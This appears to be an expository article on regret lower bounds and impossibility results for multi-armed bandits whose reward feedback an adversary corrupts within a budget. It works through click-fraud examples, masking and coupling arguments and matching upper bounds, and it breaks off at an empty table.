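# Lower bounds and impossibility results for learning under adversarial corruption

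## The learning problem, the adversary and what a lower bound claims

Machine learning theorists study learning under adversarial corruption, in which an algorithm learns from feedback, such as clicks, ratings or logged outcomes, while someone alters part of that feedback to mislead it. They want to know how much performance algorithms must lose under a given amount of tampering. An upper bound is a guarantee that one particular algorithm loses at most a stated amount. A lower bound is a theorem that every algorithm loses at least a stated amount on some problem. If more data cannot shrink the unavoidable loss, the lower bound is effectively an impossibility result.

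Much of the theory starts from the multi-armed bandit, a model of repeated choice among options that statisticians have studied since 1933, originally with medical trials in mind. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) is a textbook account. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the version with tampering.

### Two advertisements

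Suppose a website has two advertisements, A and B, and shows one of them to each visitor. Ad A gets a click from 5% of visitors and ad B from 3%, but the software that picks the ad is not given these rates. In bandit terms, each ad is an arm (or action), each visitor is a round, and a click is a reward of 1. A general bandit problem has K arms and T rounds. Arm a has a mean reward μ(a) that stays the same in every round, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The gap Δ(a) is the difference between the highest mean and μ(a), so ad B has a gap of 0.02.

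The software observes only whether the visitor clicked on the ad it showed. It therefore has to show B some number of times to discover that B is worse, and it loses 0.02 clicks on average each time.

Regret is the running total of such losses. Slivkins defines it as R(T) = T·μ* − Σₜ μ(aₜ), where μ* is the mean of the best arm and aₜ is the arm the learner plays in round t. With a million visitors, showing B to all of them loses 20,000 clicks, and showing it to 50,000 loses 1,000.

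Authors also measure regret in realized rewards, which include chance variation. Realized regret is the best single arm's total reward minus the learner's, or maxₐ Σₜ (rₜ(a) − rₜ(aₜ)). Pseudo-regret is averaged over all possible runs before the comparison arm is chosen, or maxₐ E[Σₜ (rₜ(a) − rₜ(aₜ))]. It never exceeds the average realized regret, and it can hide large losses in individual runs. A learner that finishes 300 clicks ahead of ad A in half its runs and 300 behind in the other half has a pseudo-regret of zero. For this reason, Lykouris and colleagues prefer high-probability guarantees, which hold in all but a small share δ of runs.

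### What is achievable on clean data

Two benchmarks describe the case without tampering. If the gap stays fixed while the number of rounds T grows, the best algorithms lose on the order of (log T)/Δ for each inferior arm. If someone instead chooses the gaps after T is set, to make the problem as hard as possible, every algorithm loses on the order of √(KT). With a million visitors and a gap of 0.02, (log T)/Δ is about 690 clicks and √(KT) is about 1,410, ignoring constants.

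The hardest gap is about √(K/T), which is 0.0014 for two ads and a million visitors. Confusing the ads adds almost no regret when the gap is much smaller, and the algorithm detects the difference early when the gap is much larger. Standard algorithms come within logarithmic factors of both benchmarks, so a corruption result is interesting mainly for what it adds to them. R₀ denotes the clean-case regret, which is the regret an algorithm guarantees without corruption.

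### Before or after the draw

Click fraud spoils the example. A competitor of ad A can run bots that trigger the ad again and again and never click, so that A's click rate looks low and the software moves its traffic to B. Lykouris and colleagues turn this into a protocol with four steps per round:

1. The learner assigns a probability to each arm.
2. Each arm generates a true reward from its own distribution.
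3. The adversary sees these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds. It then replaces the rewards with any values between 0 and 1.
4. The learner draws an arm according to its probabilities and receives that arm's altered reward.

The adversary in this protocol is action-blind. It knows the learner's probability of playing each arm but must choose its corruption before the arm is drawn. An action-observing adversary chooses after the arm is played. In the protocol of *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), the adversary sees both the arm and its true reward before choosing what the learner will observe.

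When rewards are corrupted, regret can be measured on either the altered rewards or the true ones. Lykouris and colleagues use the altered rewards, as does *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022), while Wang and colleagues use the true ones. The choice changes some of the lower bounds. From here on, regret means loss in true rewards unless stated otherwise.

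### Two ways to add up the tampering

The adversary needs a limit, since with unlimited changes it could make the feedback meaningless. Write cₜ(a) for the change that it would make in round t if the learner played arm a. The literature adds these changes up in two ways:

C = Σₜ |cₜ(aₜ)|

C∞ = Σₜ maxₐ |cₜ(a)|

C adds up only the changes that reached the learner. C∞ adds up the largest change the adversary prepared in each round, whether or not it reached the learner. If three visitors would all have clicked on A, and the adversary plans to erase every click on A and leave B alone, then C∞ is 3, while C is the number of those visitors to whom the learner showed A.

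| Round | Planned change to A | Planned change to B | Ad shown | Added to C | Added to C∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | B | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 1 | 3 |

An adversary who waits to see the chosen arm can equally well decide beforehand how to corrupt each arm, then apply the corruption for the arm chosen. Both measures of corruption apply to this same plan and differ only in how they count it. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) build on this observation in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*. They argue that the two adversaries can be described either by when they act or by how their corruption is measured, with the same guarantees. An action-observing adversary has budget C, and an action-blind adversary has budget C∞.

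C never exceeds C∞, because the change to one arm is never larger than the largest change to any arm. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) includes this proof. An algorithm whose regret is at most R₀ + C therefore also has regret at most R₀ + C∞. Lower bounds transfer in the other direction, from C∞ to C, because a tampering plan that fits within a C∞ budget of 100 also fits within a C budget of 100.

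The difference is larger than the inequality suggests. Wang and colleagues consider a crude attack in which the adversary spoils the reward of the best arm each time the learner plays it. Suppose the adversary erases every click on A, and the software therefore shows A only 1,000 times in a million rounds. About 50 visitors click on A during those displays, so C is about 50. To get the same effect, an action-blind adversary has to erase A's clicks across all million rounds, which takes about 50,000 erasures. The website loses nearly 20,000 clicks in either case.

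Part of this comes from how many bandit algorithms estimate rewards. If the software shows A with probability 1/1,000, an importance-weighted estimate multiplies each observed click on A by 1,000 to make up for the rounds in which A did not appear. Di and Gu (2026) point out in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* that an action-observing adversary can wait until A is shown, and then each unit of its budget moves the estimate by 1,000 units. An action-blind adversary doesn't have this advantage, because the weight of 1,000 applies only once in a thousand rounds on average, which cancels its effect in expectation.

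Randomization protects the learner here. If the algorithm is deterministic, even an action-blind adversary can work out the next arm and corrupt only that arm, which makes C∞ equal to C. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for bandits with linear rewards, where a deterministic algorithm cannot benefit from the adversary being weaker.

### A budget or a share of the data

Some papers let the adversary replace up to a share ε of the observations, called the contamination fraction, with arbitrary values. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, each replacement changes a reward by at most 1, so an adversary who replaces a share ε of T observations stays within a budget of C = εT. An adversary with that budget isn't limited to a share ε of the data, however, because it could instead shift every observation by ε. He and colleagues use the budget in this way when they treat a model that is wrong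 by up to ε in every round as a case of corruption with C = εT. If rewards had no upper limit, one replaced observation could use up any budget.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) first measures corruption by the number of corrupted rounds, then generalizes this to the sum of the corruptions' magnitudes. It also describes earlier models that restrict timing. In one, each round is corrupted independently with some probability. In another, corrupted rounds can never exceed a fixed share of the rounds so far. A total budget doesn't restrict timing, so the adversary can use all of it at the start, which is often the most effective time. Lykouris and colleagues note that corrupting on the order of log T early rounds is enough to make a standard elimination algorithm discard the best arm and never try it again.

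If C stays at 100 while T grows, the damage per round shrinks toward zero, and what matters is how the total damage compares with R₀. If the contamination fraction instead stays at 1%, a million visitors give the adversary a budget of 10,000, about seven times the √(KT) benchmark, and ten million give it 100,000. A loss proportional to this budget never averages out and becomes a suboptimality floor, an error that remains however much data the learner collects.

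### Known and unknown budgets

If the budget C is known, the software can allow for the worst case. After n displays of an ad, tampering that totals C can have moved the ad's average by at most C/n. With C = 100 and 5,000 displays, that is 0.02, which equals the gap between A and B. Ignoring constants and ordinary noise, the software has to show B about 5,000 times before it can safely rule B out, and this loses 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 clicks.

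Knowing the budget means having a valid upper limit on it, which can be loose. If the software were given a budget of 1,000 when the adversary's actual budget was only 100, it would go on showing B for 50,000 displays and lose about 1,000 clicks. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) gives the same caution for a wider class of reward models, where an overestimate is safe but can raise the regret bound.

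An algorithm for an unknown budget is not told the budget, and its guarantee depends on the amount of corruption that actually occurred. Any lower bound for a known budget also holds for an unknown one, since a learner that is told the budget can ignore it. A lower bound for an unknown budget need not hold when the budget is known, so it matters which case a theorem covers.

### Notation

Notation in this literature is inconsistent. He et al. write K for the number of rounds, so their √K is √T in most other papers. Lykouris et al. and Gupta et al. write plain C for the action-blind budget, which elsewhere is marked with a prime or an infinity sign.

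| Work | Rounds | Action-observing budget | Action-blind budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | T | none | C |
| Gupta and colleagues | T | none | C |
| He and colleagues | K | C | C′ |
| Liu and colleagues | T | C | C∞ |
| Wang and colleagues | T | C | C′ |
| Di and Gu | T | C | C∞ |

The names for adversaries also vary. "Strong" consistently means action-observing, but Di and Gu call the action-blind adversary "weak", while Wang and colleagues call it "medium" and reserve "weak" for an adversary that does not react to the learner's choices. From here on, K is the number of arms, T is the number of rounds, and C and C∞ have the meanings given above, regardless of the original paper's notation.

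### What a lower bound claims

The standard lower bound for clean bandits is that, for any algorithm, there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least a constant times √(KT). The bad problem may depend on the algorithm. For example, software that always shows ad A has no regret if A is better, but a regret of 20,000 clicks if the two click rates are swapped. An algorithm can therefore have regret below this bound on some problems, but not on all of them.

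Slivkins calls such a bound "worst-case" because the algorithm may still have low regret on most other problems, so the bound doesn't predict the loss on a typical website. The constant can also be small. In *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) it is 1/24, which for two ads and a million visitors guarantees a loss of only about 59 clicks. Theorists care more about how the loss grows with K, T and C, and they write Ω(√(KT)) for "at least some constant times √(KT)".

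A lower bound under corruption means that for every algorithm there exist reward distributions and a way of spending the budget that together force the stated regret. The distributions and the corruption may depend on the algorithm, but many proofs establish more. A common technique is to draw the problem at random from a small family and show that every algorithm does badly on average over the draw. The same random draw works against all algorithms, so a fraudster could do harm without having seen the website's code. This average is still taken over a family of problems chosen to be difficult.

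Some lower bounds cover only algorithms that meet a condition. The log T/Δ benchmark covers only those with reasonably low regret on all problems. Without this condition, software that always shows A would be a counterexample on every problem where A is better. Other bounds hold only in a certain range. Wang and colleagues assume more than KC rounds for their bound of order KC, because a learner loses at most 1 per round and a bound larger than T would be false.

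## How making two problems look alike forces regret in proportion to the budget

Most lower bounds in this field rest on one argument, masking. The adversary alters the feedback so that two problems with different best arms produce the same observations, which leaves the learner no way to tell which problem it faces. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose two problems that differ in which arm is best.
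2. Find a way to alter the rewards so that the learner observes the same thing in both problems.
3. Work out how many rounds of this the budget can pay for.
4. Add up what the learner loses in those rounds, in whichever problem its choices suit less.

### Rewards without noise

The argument is simplest when rewards aren't random. Lykouris and colleagues sketch a case with two arms and a gap of 1. In the A-world, arm A always pays 1 and arm B always pays 0. In the B-world, the rewards are swapped. Suppose the budget is 200. In each of the first 200 rounds, the adversary uses one unit of budget to change the better arm's reward from 1 to 0, so in both worlds the learner observes 0 whichever arm it plays. An action-blind adversary can do this too, because it doesn't need to know which arm the learner will play.

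The learner's choices depend only on past observations and its own random numbers, neither of which differs between the worlds, so on average it plays A equally often in both. Suppose it plays A in 120 of the 200 rounds and B in 80. It then loses 80 in the A-world and 120 in the B-world. The two losses sum to 200 for any split, so the learner loses at least 100 in one of the worlds. A learner that always plays A loses nothing in the A-world and 200 in the B-world, while one that tosses a fair coin loses 100 in each. In general, Lykouris and colleagues get a regret of C/2.

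Once the budget is gone, the learner can find the better arm by playing each arm once. It can't win back what it lost, because regret on the true rewards compares every round with the best arm, and no round can beat the best arm here. (On the altered rewards, the two arms really are equal during the masked rounds, so the calculation changes, as the next section explains.)

In this example, the learner can detect the tampering, since neither world would produce zeros from both arms without it. But this doesn't help, because the learner sees the same zeros whichever arm's rewards the adversary is lowering.

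*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) gives a version for linear bandits, in which each arm has a list of numerical features and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. In its example, each arm has a single feature, 1 for one arm and −1 for the other, and the unknown weight is either 1 or −1, so one arm has mean reward 1 and the other −1. The adversary shifts every reward to 0 for ⌊C⌋ rounds (C rounded down), and the learner's regret is at least ⌊C⌋ for one of the two possible weights.

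This is twice the loss per unit of budget that Lykouris and colleagues get, because the adversary moves both arms to the midpoint and each change covers only half the gap. In the example with rewards of 0 and 1, the adversary can likewise change every reward to 1/2. It then spends half a unit per round, so its 200 units last 400 rounds and the learner loses at least 200. The loss still grows in proportion to C, but with a larger constant.

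### Rewards of 0 or 1

Clicks and ratings are noisy, so now suppose that rewards are random and always 0 or 1. In the A-world, A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. In the B-world, these probabilities are swapped. The gap Δ is 0.1.

The adversary hides the better arm by changing each of its 1s to a 0 with probability 1/6. This lowers the chance of observing a 1 from 0.6 to 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, so both arms look like fair coins in both worlds. Subtracting 0.1 from each of the better arm's rewards would not work, because values such as 0.9 would appear only on that arm and identify it.

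An erasure uses one unit of budget and happens in 0.6 × 1/6 = 10% of rounds, so the adversary uses 0.1 units per round on average, which equals the gap. A budget of C = 200 therefore lasts about 200/0.1 = 2,000 rounds. In one of the worlds, the learner plays the worse arm in at least half of these rounds on average and loses 0.1 each time. Its total loss is at least about 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, which is again C/2.

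The gap cancels out. A smaller gap is cheaper to hide, so the masking lasts longer, but each mistake also costs the learner less. With a budget of 200, the figures are:

| Gap Δ | Masked rounds (C/Δ) | Rounds on the worse arm | Loss in each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 |

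Wang and colleagues use a noiseless version of the same cancellation. The best arm gives a small reward of ε and every other arm gives 0, so the adversary can hide the best arm for ⌊C/ε⌋ plays, and ε does not appear in the final bound.

The calculation assumes that T is at least C/Δ, so the adversary has time to use its whole budget. In a shorter run, the adversary can mask every round, and the learner loses about ΔT/2, which is less than C/2.

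The adversary can't hide the gap with less corruption by choosing which 1s to erase. Lowering an arm's average observed reward by Δ takes changes that average at least Δ per round, because the shift in the average can't exceed the average size of the changes.

### Coupling the two histories

So far, "looks the same" has meant that the observations have the same probabilities in both worlds. Many proofs make this concrete with a coupling, which runs both worlds on the same random draws to compare their histories round by round.

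For each arm and round, let U be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An arm with mean 0.5 gives reward 1 if U is below 0.5, and an arm with mean 0.6 gives reward 1 if U is below 0.6. The two rewards differ only when U lies between 0.5 and 0.6, which has probability 0.1. If the adversary changes the better arm's reward from 1 to 0 in exactly those rounds, that arm's observed rewards match those of an arm with mean 0.5 in every round. If the learner also uses the same internal random numbers in both problems, it makes the same choices in both.

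The adversary can't see U, only that the better arm returned 1. But when that arm returns 1, U lies in the critical band with probability 1/6, so changing each 1 to 0 with probability 1/6 has the same effect.

*Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (2020) contains a coupling of this kind for best-arm identification, where the learner is judged only on whether it names the best arm at the end. The adversary tampers in only one of the two worlds. It erases each of the best arm's 1s with probability 2Δ/w, where w is that arm's mean, which lowers the arm's apparent mean by 2Δ. With the numbers above, the adversary erases each of A's 1s with probability 1/3, so A appears to have a mean of 0.4 while B stays at 0.5. The observations are the same as in an untouched world where A has a mean of 0.4 and B is the best arm.

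If the budget does not run out, the learner names the same arm in both worlds and is wrong in one of them. Its success probabilities in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1 + p, where p is the probability that the budget runs out. If p is 1/4, the learner succeeds with probability at most 5/8 in at least one of the worlds.

Tampering in only one world forces less regret for the same budget. The adversary has to push A past B, so it uses 0.2 per round and its 200 units last only 1,000 rounds. The two worlds' losses then sum to 100, so the learner must lose at least 50 in one of them. The advantage is that the other world contains no tampering.

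The coupling also works for other kinds of reward. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* applies it to a family of distributions that includes the Poisson. The adversary can replace each reward from the better arm with one that is never larger and follows the worse arm's distribution. Since every change is downward, the average change equals the difference between the two means, so hiding the gap again uses an average of Δ of the corruption budget per round.

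### Keeping a random attack within its budget

The argument has a gap when rewards are 0 or 1. Masking 2,000 rounds uses 200 units of the budget on average, but the number of erasures varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 13, so the adversary needs more than 200 in roughly half of all runs. The budget is a hard limit, so the adversary has to stop when it runs out, and the learner then begins to observe the true rewards.

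Proofs usually limit the chance that the adversary exceeds its budget by planning a shorter attack and applying Markov's inequality, which states that a nonnegative quantity with average a is at least b with probability at most a/b. For example, if the adversary needs 50 erasures on average, it needs 200 or more with probability at most 1/4.

Suppose the adversary plans to mask m rounds. The proof then runs as follows:

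1. The planned attack costs mΔ on average, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds the budget with probability at most mΔ/C.
2. With an unlimited budget, the adversary would make the learner play the worse arm at least m/2 times on average in one of the two worlds.
3. The real attack is identical to the unlimited one in every run where the cost stays within C. In the remaining runs, assume in the learner's favor that it never plays the worse arm. This removes at most m plays, with probability at most mΔ/C.
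4. The learner therefore plays the worse arm at least m/2 − m × (mΔ/C) times on average, and each play costs Δ.

The best choice is m = C/(4Δ), which gives a regret of at least C/16. With Δ = 0.1 and C = 200, the adversary plans for 500 rounds with total corruption averaging 50, and the regret is at least 12.5.

This is much less than the 100 from the rough calculation, mostly because Markov's inequality is crude. Because the erasures here are independent from round to round, the adversary can plan 1,700 rounds. It needs 170 erasures on average and exceeds 200 in about 1% of runs, and the same four steps guarantee a loss of more than 80.

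Theorists often accept the weaker constant from Markov's inequality because it requires only the expected corruption. An adversary that observes actions corrupts rewards only when the learner plays the better arm, so the total corruption depends on everything the learner has done so far. A sharper estimate would have to account for this dependence.

*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* also fixes the number of rounds first, then chooses a gap small enough for the budget to cover the whole run. With two arms, T = 1,000,000 rounds and a budget of C = 200, the gap is Δ = C/(4T) = 0.00005. In at least three quarters of runs, the learner never receives any evidence of which arm is better. Its regret is still at least C/16.

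### Telling the learner everything about the attack

The argument holds even if the learner knows the budget C, the gap, both candidate worlds and the adversary's complete plan, because both arms still look like fair coins while the masking lasts. The learner can ignore the data from those rounds, but it has to play in each of them without knowing which arm is better. Bogunovic and colleagues state explicitly that their bound holds when C is known.

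Unlike the (log T)/Δ benchmark, the argument places no condition on how well the algorithm performs on clean data. Lykouris and colleagues point out that the linear loss is unavoidable regardless, so accepting a higher R₀ doesn't remove it.

Clean-data lower bounds still apply alongside the masking bound. The two bounds use different hard problems, so they cannot simply be added. But the worst-case regret is at least the larger of the two, which is at least half their sum. With the clean benchmark of √(KT), every algorithm therefore has worst-case regret of order at least √(KT) + C.

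For two arms and a million rounds, a budget of 200 therefore adds little to the 1,410 or so that noise already costs.

### When the best arm changes from round to round

A website usually knows something about each visitor, and the best ad may differ between visitors. Theorists call this problem a contextual bandit. The adversary can still mask its tampering here, despite the variety of visitors.

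*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives a short proof. Each visitor has a feature x, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0, and arm 2 gives x in one problem and −x in the other. For the first ⌊C⌋ rounds, the adversary changes arm 2's reward to 0 whenever the learner plays it. This uses at most 1 unit of the corruption budget per round, and the learner observes only zeros during these rounds.

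In any round, the learner's choice is wrong in one of the two worlds and adds |x| to the regret there. The proof counts only visitors with x above 1/2. They make up a quarter of the total, and each mistake on them adds at least 1/2 to the regret, so the regret averaged over the two worlds is at least C/16. Counting every visitor raises this bound to C/4, since |x| is 1/2 on average and the choice is wrong in one of the two worlds. The paper then combines this bound with its clean-data lower bound, of order log² T, again by taking half the sum.

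Bogunovic and colleagues assume that the contexts' features vary randomly enough for the data to cover every direction of the feature space. A greedy algorithm, which always plays the arm with the highest estimated reward, can then learn without deliberate exploration. They prove that corruption adds a term of order C log T to its regret, even though the algorithm doesn't know C.

A masking argument shows that regret of order C remains unavoidable. For ⌊C⌋ rounds, the adversary shifts the mean rewards to 0 without changing the noise, so the learner learns nothing. The argument requires only that some fixed fraction of the arms, such as 1%, be worse than the best arm by a fixed amount in every round.

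### A guarantee that matches

A lower bound of order C would be less informative if every known algorithm lost far more. For two arms, a simple algorithm comes close to it when C is known. Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, which plays the remaining arms in turn, keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward and drops an arm once its interval lies entirely below another's. Their change is to widen the intervals. After n plays of an arm, the interval extends in each direction by

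√(log(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n

The square-root term in each arm's confidence interval covers ordinary noise, and C/n is the most that an adversary with corruption budget C can move the average of n observations. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true mean therefore stays inside its interval, and the algorithm never drops the best arm.

Wang and colleagues bound how long a worse arm survives. Noise moves each average by at most Δ/8 once n is at least 64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ², and tampering moves each average by at most Δ/8 once n is at least 8C/Δ. When both conditions hold, the observed averages are within Δ/4 of the true means, so the two arms' averages are at least Δ/2 apart. The elimination rule requires a difference of twice the half-width, which is at most 2 × (Δ/8 + Δ/8) = Δ/2, so the algorithm drops the worse arm.

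Adding the two requirements and multiplying by the loss of Δ per play gives

regret ≤ 64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ + 8C

for two arms. The gap cancels out of the corruption term, as it does in the lower bound. Up to constants, the algorithm keeps testing the worse arm for as long as the adversary could afford to mask the difference, which is C/Δ rounds in both cases.

The original analysis by Lykouris and colleagues is looser. Their lemma allows tampering to cause up to 6C/Δ² plays, which adds regret of order C/Δ. With Δ = 0.1 and C = 200, that is 120,000 plays and a loss of 12,000, compared with 16,000 plays and a loss of 1,600 in Wang and colleagues' analysis. Lykouris and colleagues remarked that C could replace C/Δ in this bound, and Wang and colleagues proved this with an argument that covers adversaries who observe the learner's actions.

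The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For a budget of 200, the upper bound allows a loss of 1,600 from tampering, while the masking argument forces a loss of about 100. With a million rounds and δ = 1%, the upper bound also includes about 12,700 for ordinary noise, so tampering accounts for a small part of the total. The bounds agree only that the loss from tampering grows in proportion to the budget, so doubling a large budget doubles the unavoidable loss.

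Wang and colleagues also cover very small gaps, where the bound log T/Δ is too large to be useful. Their modified algorithm stops eliminating arms after a set number of plays and keeps playing those that remain. For two arms, its regret is of order √(T log T) + C, which matches the lower bound of √T + C except for the logarithm. For linear bandits with a known budget and a fixed number of features, Bogunovic and colleagues show that the best achievable regret is between √T + C and √T + C log T, up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors. With more arms or features, C is multiplied by a factor that a later section covers.

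In simulations, Bogunovic and colleagues ran the greedy algorithm on a synthetic problem with 25 arms and found that its regret after 3,500 rounds grew linearly with the budget C, consistent with the theoretical rate. They tested only a few attacks, so a stronger one could make regret grow faster with C.

Widening the intervals makes the algorithm take longer to drop bad arms whether or not anyone is tampering, and Lykouris and colleagues note that its regret is proportional to C even on clean data. The masking bound doesn't require this regret on clean data, because it concerns only problems in which the adversary uses its budget.

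## How the answer changes when the altered rewards count

The masking argument counts the learner's losses on the true rewards. This suits click fraud because, as Gupta and colleagues argue, the website wants to do well with its real visitors, not with the bots. In other applications, the alteration changes what the learner receives. Lykouris and colleagues mention a restaurant that becomes less pleasant during construction next door, so anyone sent there has a worse evening. Ito's *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) gives the case of a forecaster who follows experts. If someone corrupts the experts' predictions themselves, the forecaster's own predictions get worse, and regret should be measured on the corrupted results.

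The adversary in this section is always action-blind, so its budget is C∞.

### Why the C/2 argument fails

In the noiseless example of the previous section, both arms have an altered reward of 0 while the masking lasts, so the learner loses nothing by playing either one. Once the masking ends, it loses at most 1 while finding the better arm, so its regret on the altered rewards is at most 1, compared with at least 100 on the true rewards in one of the two worlds.

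Gupta and colleagues describe an example in which the learner's losses in some rounds are offset by gains in others. Arm A always gives a reward of 1 and arm B always gives 0, but in each round the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2. Each arm then gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose the learner divides its plays evenly over 400 rounds, about 200 of which are swapped. It chooses B in about 100 of the unswapped rounds, losing 1 each time relative to A, and in about 100 of the swapped rounds, gaining 1 each time. Its regret is about zero on the altered rewards but about 200 on the true rewards.

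Gupta and colleagues note that an algorithm designed for fully adversarial rewards, such as Exp3, has regret of order √T on the altered rewards for any amount of corruption, because it makes no assumption about where rewards come from. No algorithm can guarantee this on the true rewards, where regret must grow in proportion to the corruption budget.

### Converting one kind of regret into the other

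Altering the rewards changes the learner's total and the comparison arm's total by at most C∞ each. Regret is the difference between these totals, so regret on the altered rewards and regret on the original rewards differ by at most 2C∞, as Ito points out.

This is why a bound far below C∞ on the altered rewards doesn't contradict the masking bound. Zimmert and Seldin proved such a bound in 2021 for an algorithm called Tsallis-INF. With two arms, its pseudo-regret on the altered rewards is at most of order

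log T/Δ + √(C∞ log T/Δ)

and the algorithm doesn't need to know C∞. With a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and a budget of 10,000, this is about 138 + 1,175, or 1,300, ignoring constants. On the true rewards, the masking argument forces a loss of about 5,000. The difference of 3,700 is well within the 20,000 that the conversion allows.

Converting the bound to true rewards adds at most 2C∞. The square root of a product is at most the average of its two factors, so √(C∞ log T/Δ) is at most half of C∞ + log T/Δ. The same algorithm therefore has regret of order log T/Δ + C∞ on the true rewards, which is the best possible order in C∞. In the other direction, a guarantee of order log T/Δ + C∞ on the true rewards gives only the same order on the altered rewards, not the bound with √(C∞ log T/Δ).

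The square-root bound improves on the linear one only when C∞ is larger than log T/Δ, which is 138 in this example. For a budget of 200, √(C∞ log T/Δ) is about 166, so the improvement is small.

### Where the square root comes from

The proof combines an upper and a lower bound on the same regret. Let R be the pseudo-regret on the altered rewards and S the expected number of times the learner plays the worse arm.

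1. For some algorithms, R is at most √(A·S), where A is of order log T for two arms. This holds however the rewards arise. A learner that rarely plays the worse arm therefore has low regret, and even one that plays it all the time has regret of at most √(A·T).
2. On the true rewards, the regret is exactly Δ·S. The conversion takes away at most 2C∞, so R is at least ΔS − 2C∞.
3. Rearranging the second bound gives S ≤ (R + 2C∞)/Δ. Putting this into the first gives R² ≤ A(R + 2C∞)/Δ.
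4. Solving for R gives R ≤ A/Δ + √(2A·C∞/Δ).

Corruption can make the learner play the worse arm about C∞/Δ extra times, as in the masking argument, but the regret on the altered rewards grows only with the square root of the number of such plays. Ito takes this technique from Zimmert and Seldin and applies it to learning from expert advice, where the learner sees every option's result after each round and A is of order log N for N experts.

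The first step relies on the adversary not knowing which arm the learner will draw. If the adversary can alter a reward after seeing the arm, the altered rewards depend on the draw, and Ito notes that the usual formula for expected regret no longer holds in general.

### How realized regret can still reach the size of the budget

Lykouris and colleagues adapt Auer and Chiang's 2016 argument for adversarial rewards to prove that the regret in individual runs can be much larger than the pseudo-regret. The theorem covers any algorithm whose pseudo-regret on clean two-armed problems is at most c·log T/Δ for some constant c. For any two exponents ε < ε′ between 0 and 1, there is a budget C∞ between T^ε and T^ε′ for which the realized regret on the altered rewards is of order C∞, with a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows.

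The proof goes as follows, with Δ = 0.1:

1. **Clean run.** Arm A pays 1 with probability 0.4 and arm B with probability 0.5, and nobody tampers. Each play of A costs 0.1, so the learner can play A at most c·log T/Δ² times on average over the whole run.
2. **A stretch with few plays of A.** Divide the rounds between T^ε and T^ε′ into blocks that run from round n to round 3n, from 3n to 9n, and so on. The number of blocks grows in proportion to log T, as does the limit on plays of A. Some block must therefore contain at most c̃ plays of A on average, where c̃ is of order 1/((ε′ − ε)Δ²) and doesn't grow with T. Let this block run from n to 3n.
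3. **Corrupted run.** Now let A's true probability be 0.6, so that A is the best arm. For the first n rounds, the adversary erases each of A's 1s with probability 1/3, which makes A look like a 0.4 arm. Then it stops. A budget of C∞ = n always covers this, since no change exceeds 1, which is why the paper writes the block as [C, 3C).
4. **The learner misses the change.** Until round n, the learner's observations have the same probabilities as in the clean run. After that, it can find out that A has improved only by playing A. In the clean run, it plays A at most 2c̃ times in the block with probability at least 1/2, by Markov's inequality. Any particular list of 2c̃ rewards from A is at most (0.6/0.4)^(2c̃) times less likely in the corrupted run. The learner therefore plays A no more than 2c̃ times there with probability at least ½·(2/3)^(2c̃), which doesn't depend on T.
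5. **Gains and losses.** On the altered rewards, B is better than A by 0.1 in the first n rounds, so the learner gains up to 0.1n compared with always playing A. In the next 2n rounds, A is better by 0.1 and the learner hardly plays it, so it loses about 0.2n. After round 3n, A remains better, and the learner can recover only through lucky draws, which with high probability are worth at most log T.

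The net loss is about 0.1n, which is proportional to the budget. Lykouris and colleagues allow for chance by raising the early gain to 1.1Δn and lowering the later loss to 1.9Δn, which still leaves a net loss of 0.8Δn minus smaller terms. The block has to be longer than the period before it, or the early gains would offset the later losses.

The probability in step 4 can be extremely small. With c = 1, ε = 1/4 and ε′ = 3/4, c̃ is about 220 and the guaranteed probability is about 10⁻⁷⁸, partly because the estimate allows for the unlikely case in which A returns 0 on every play in the block. The theorem shows how the loss scales with T, but it gives no useful estimate of the risk for a website with a million visitors.

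The result also depends on how low the clean-data regret is. If the algorithm is allowed a clean regret of order log² T, it can play A on the order of log T/Δ² times in every block, which is enough to notice the change with high probability, and the argument fails. Between these cases, Lykouris and colleagues show that if the clean regret is of order log^(1+α) T with α below 1, there is a budget for which the average of the positive part of the regret, counting runs with negative regret as zero, is still at least of order T^(ε−δ) for every δ > 0.

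### How a square root and a linear loss fit together

The two results are compatible because, in pseudo-regret, gains in some runs offset losses in others. Suppose n = 10,000 in the construction above and the learner plays B for the first 10,000 rounds. In some runs it then fails to detect the change and keeps playing B until round 30,000, while in others it detects the change immediately and switches to A.

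| Run | Regret counted on | Rounds 1 to 10,000 | Rounds 10,001 to 30,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
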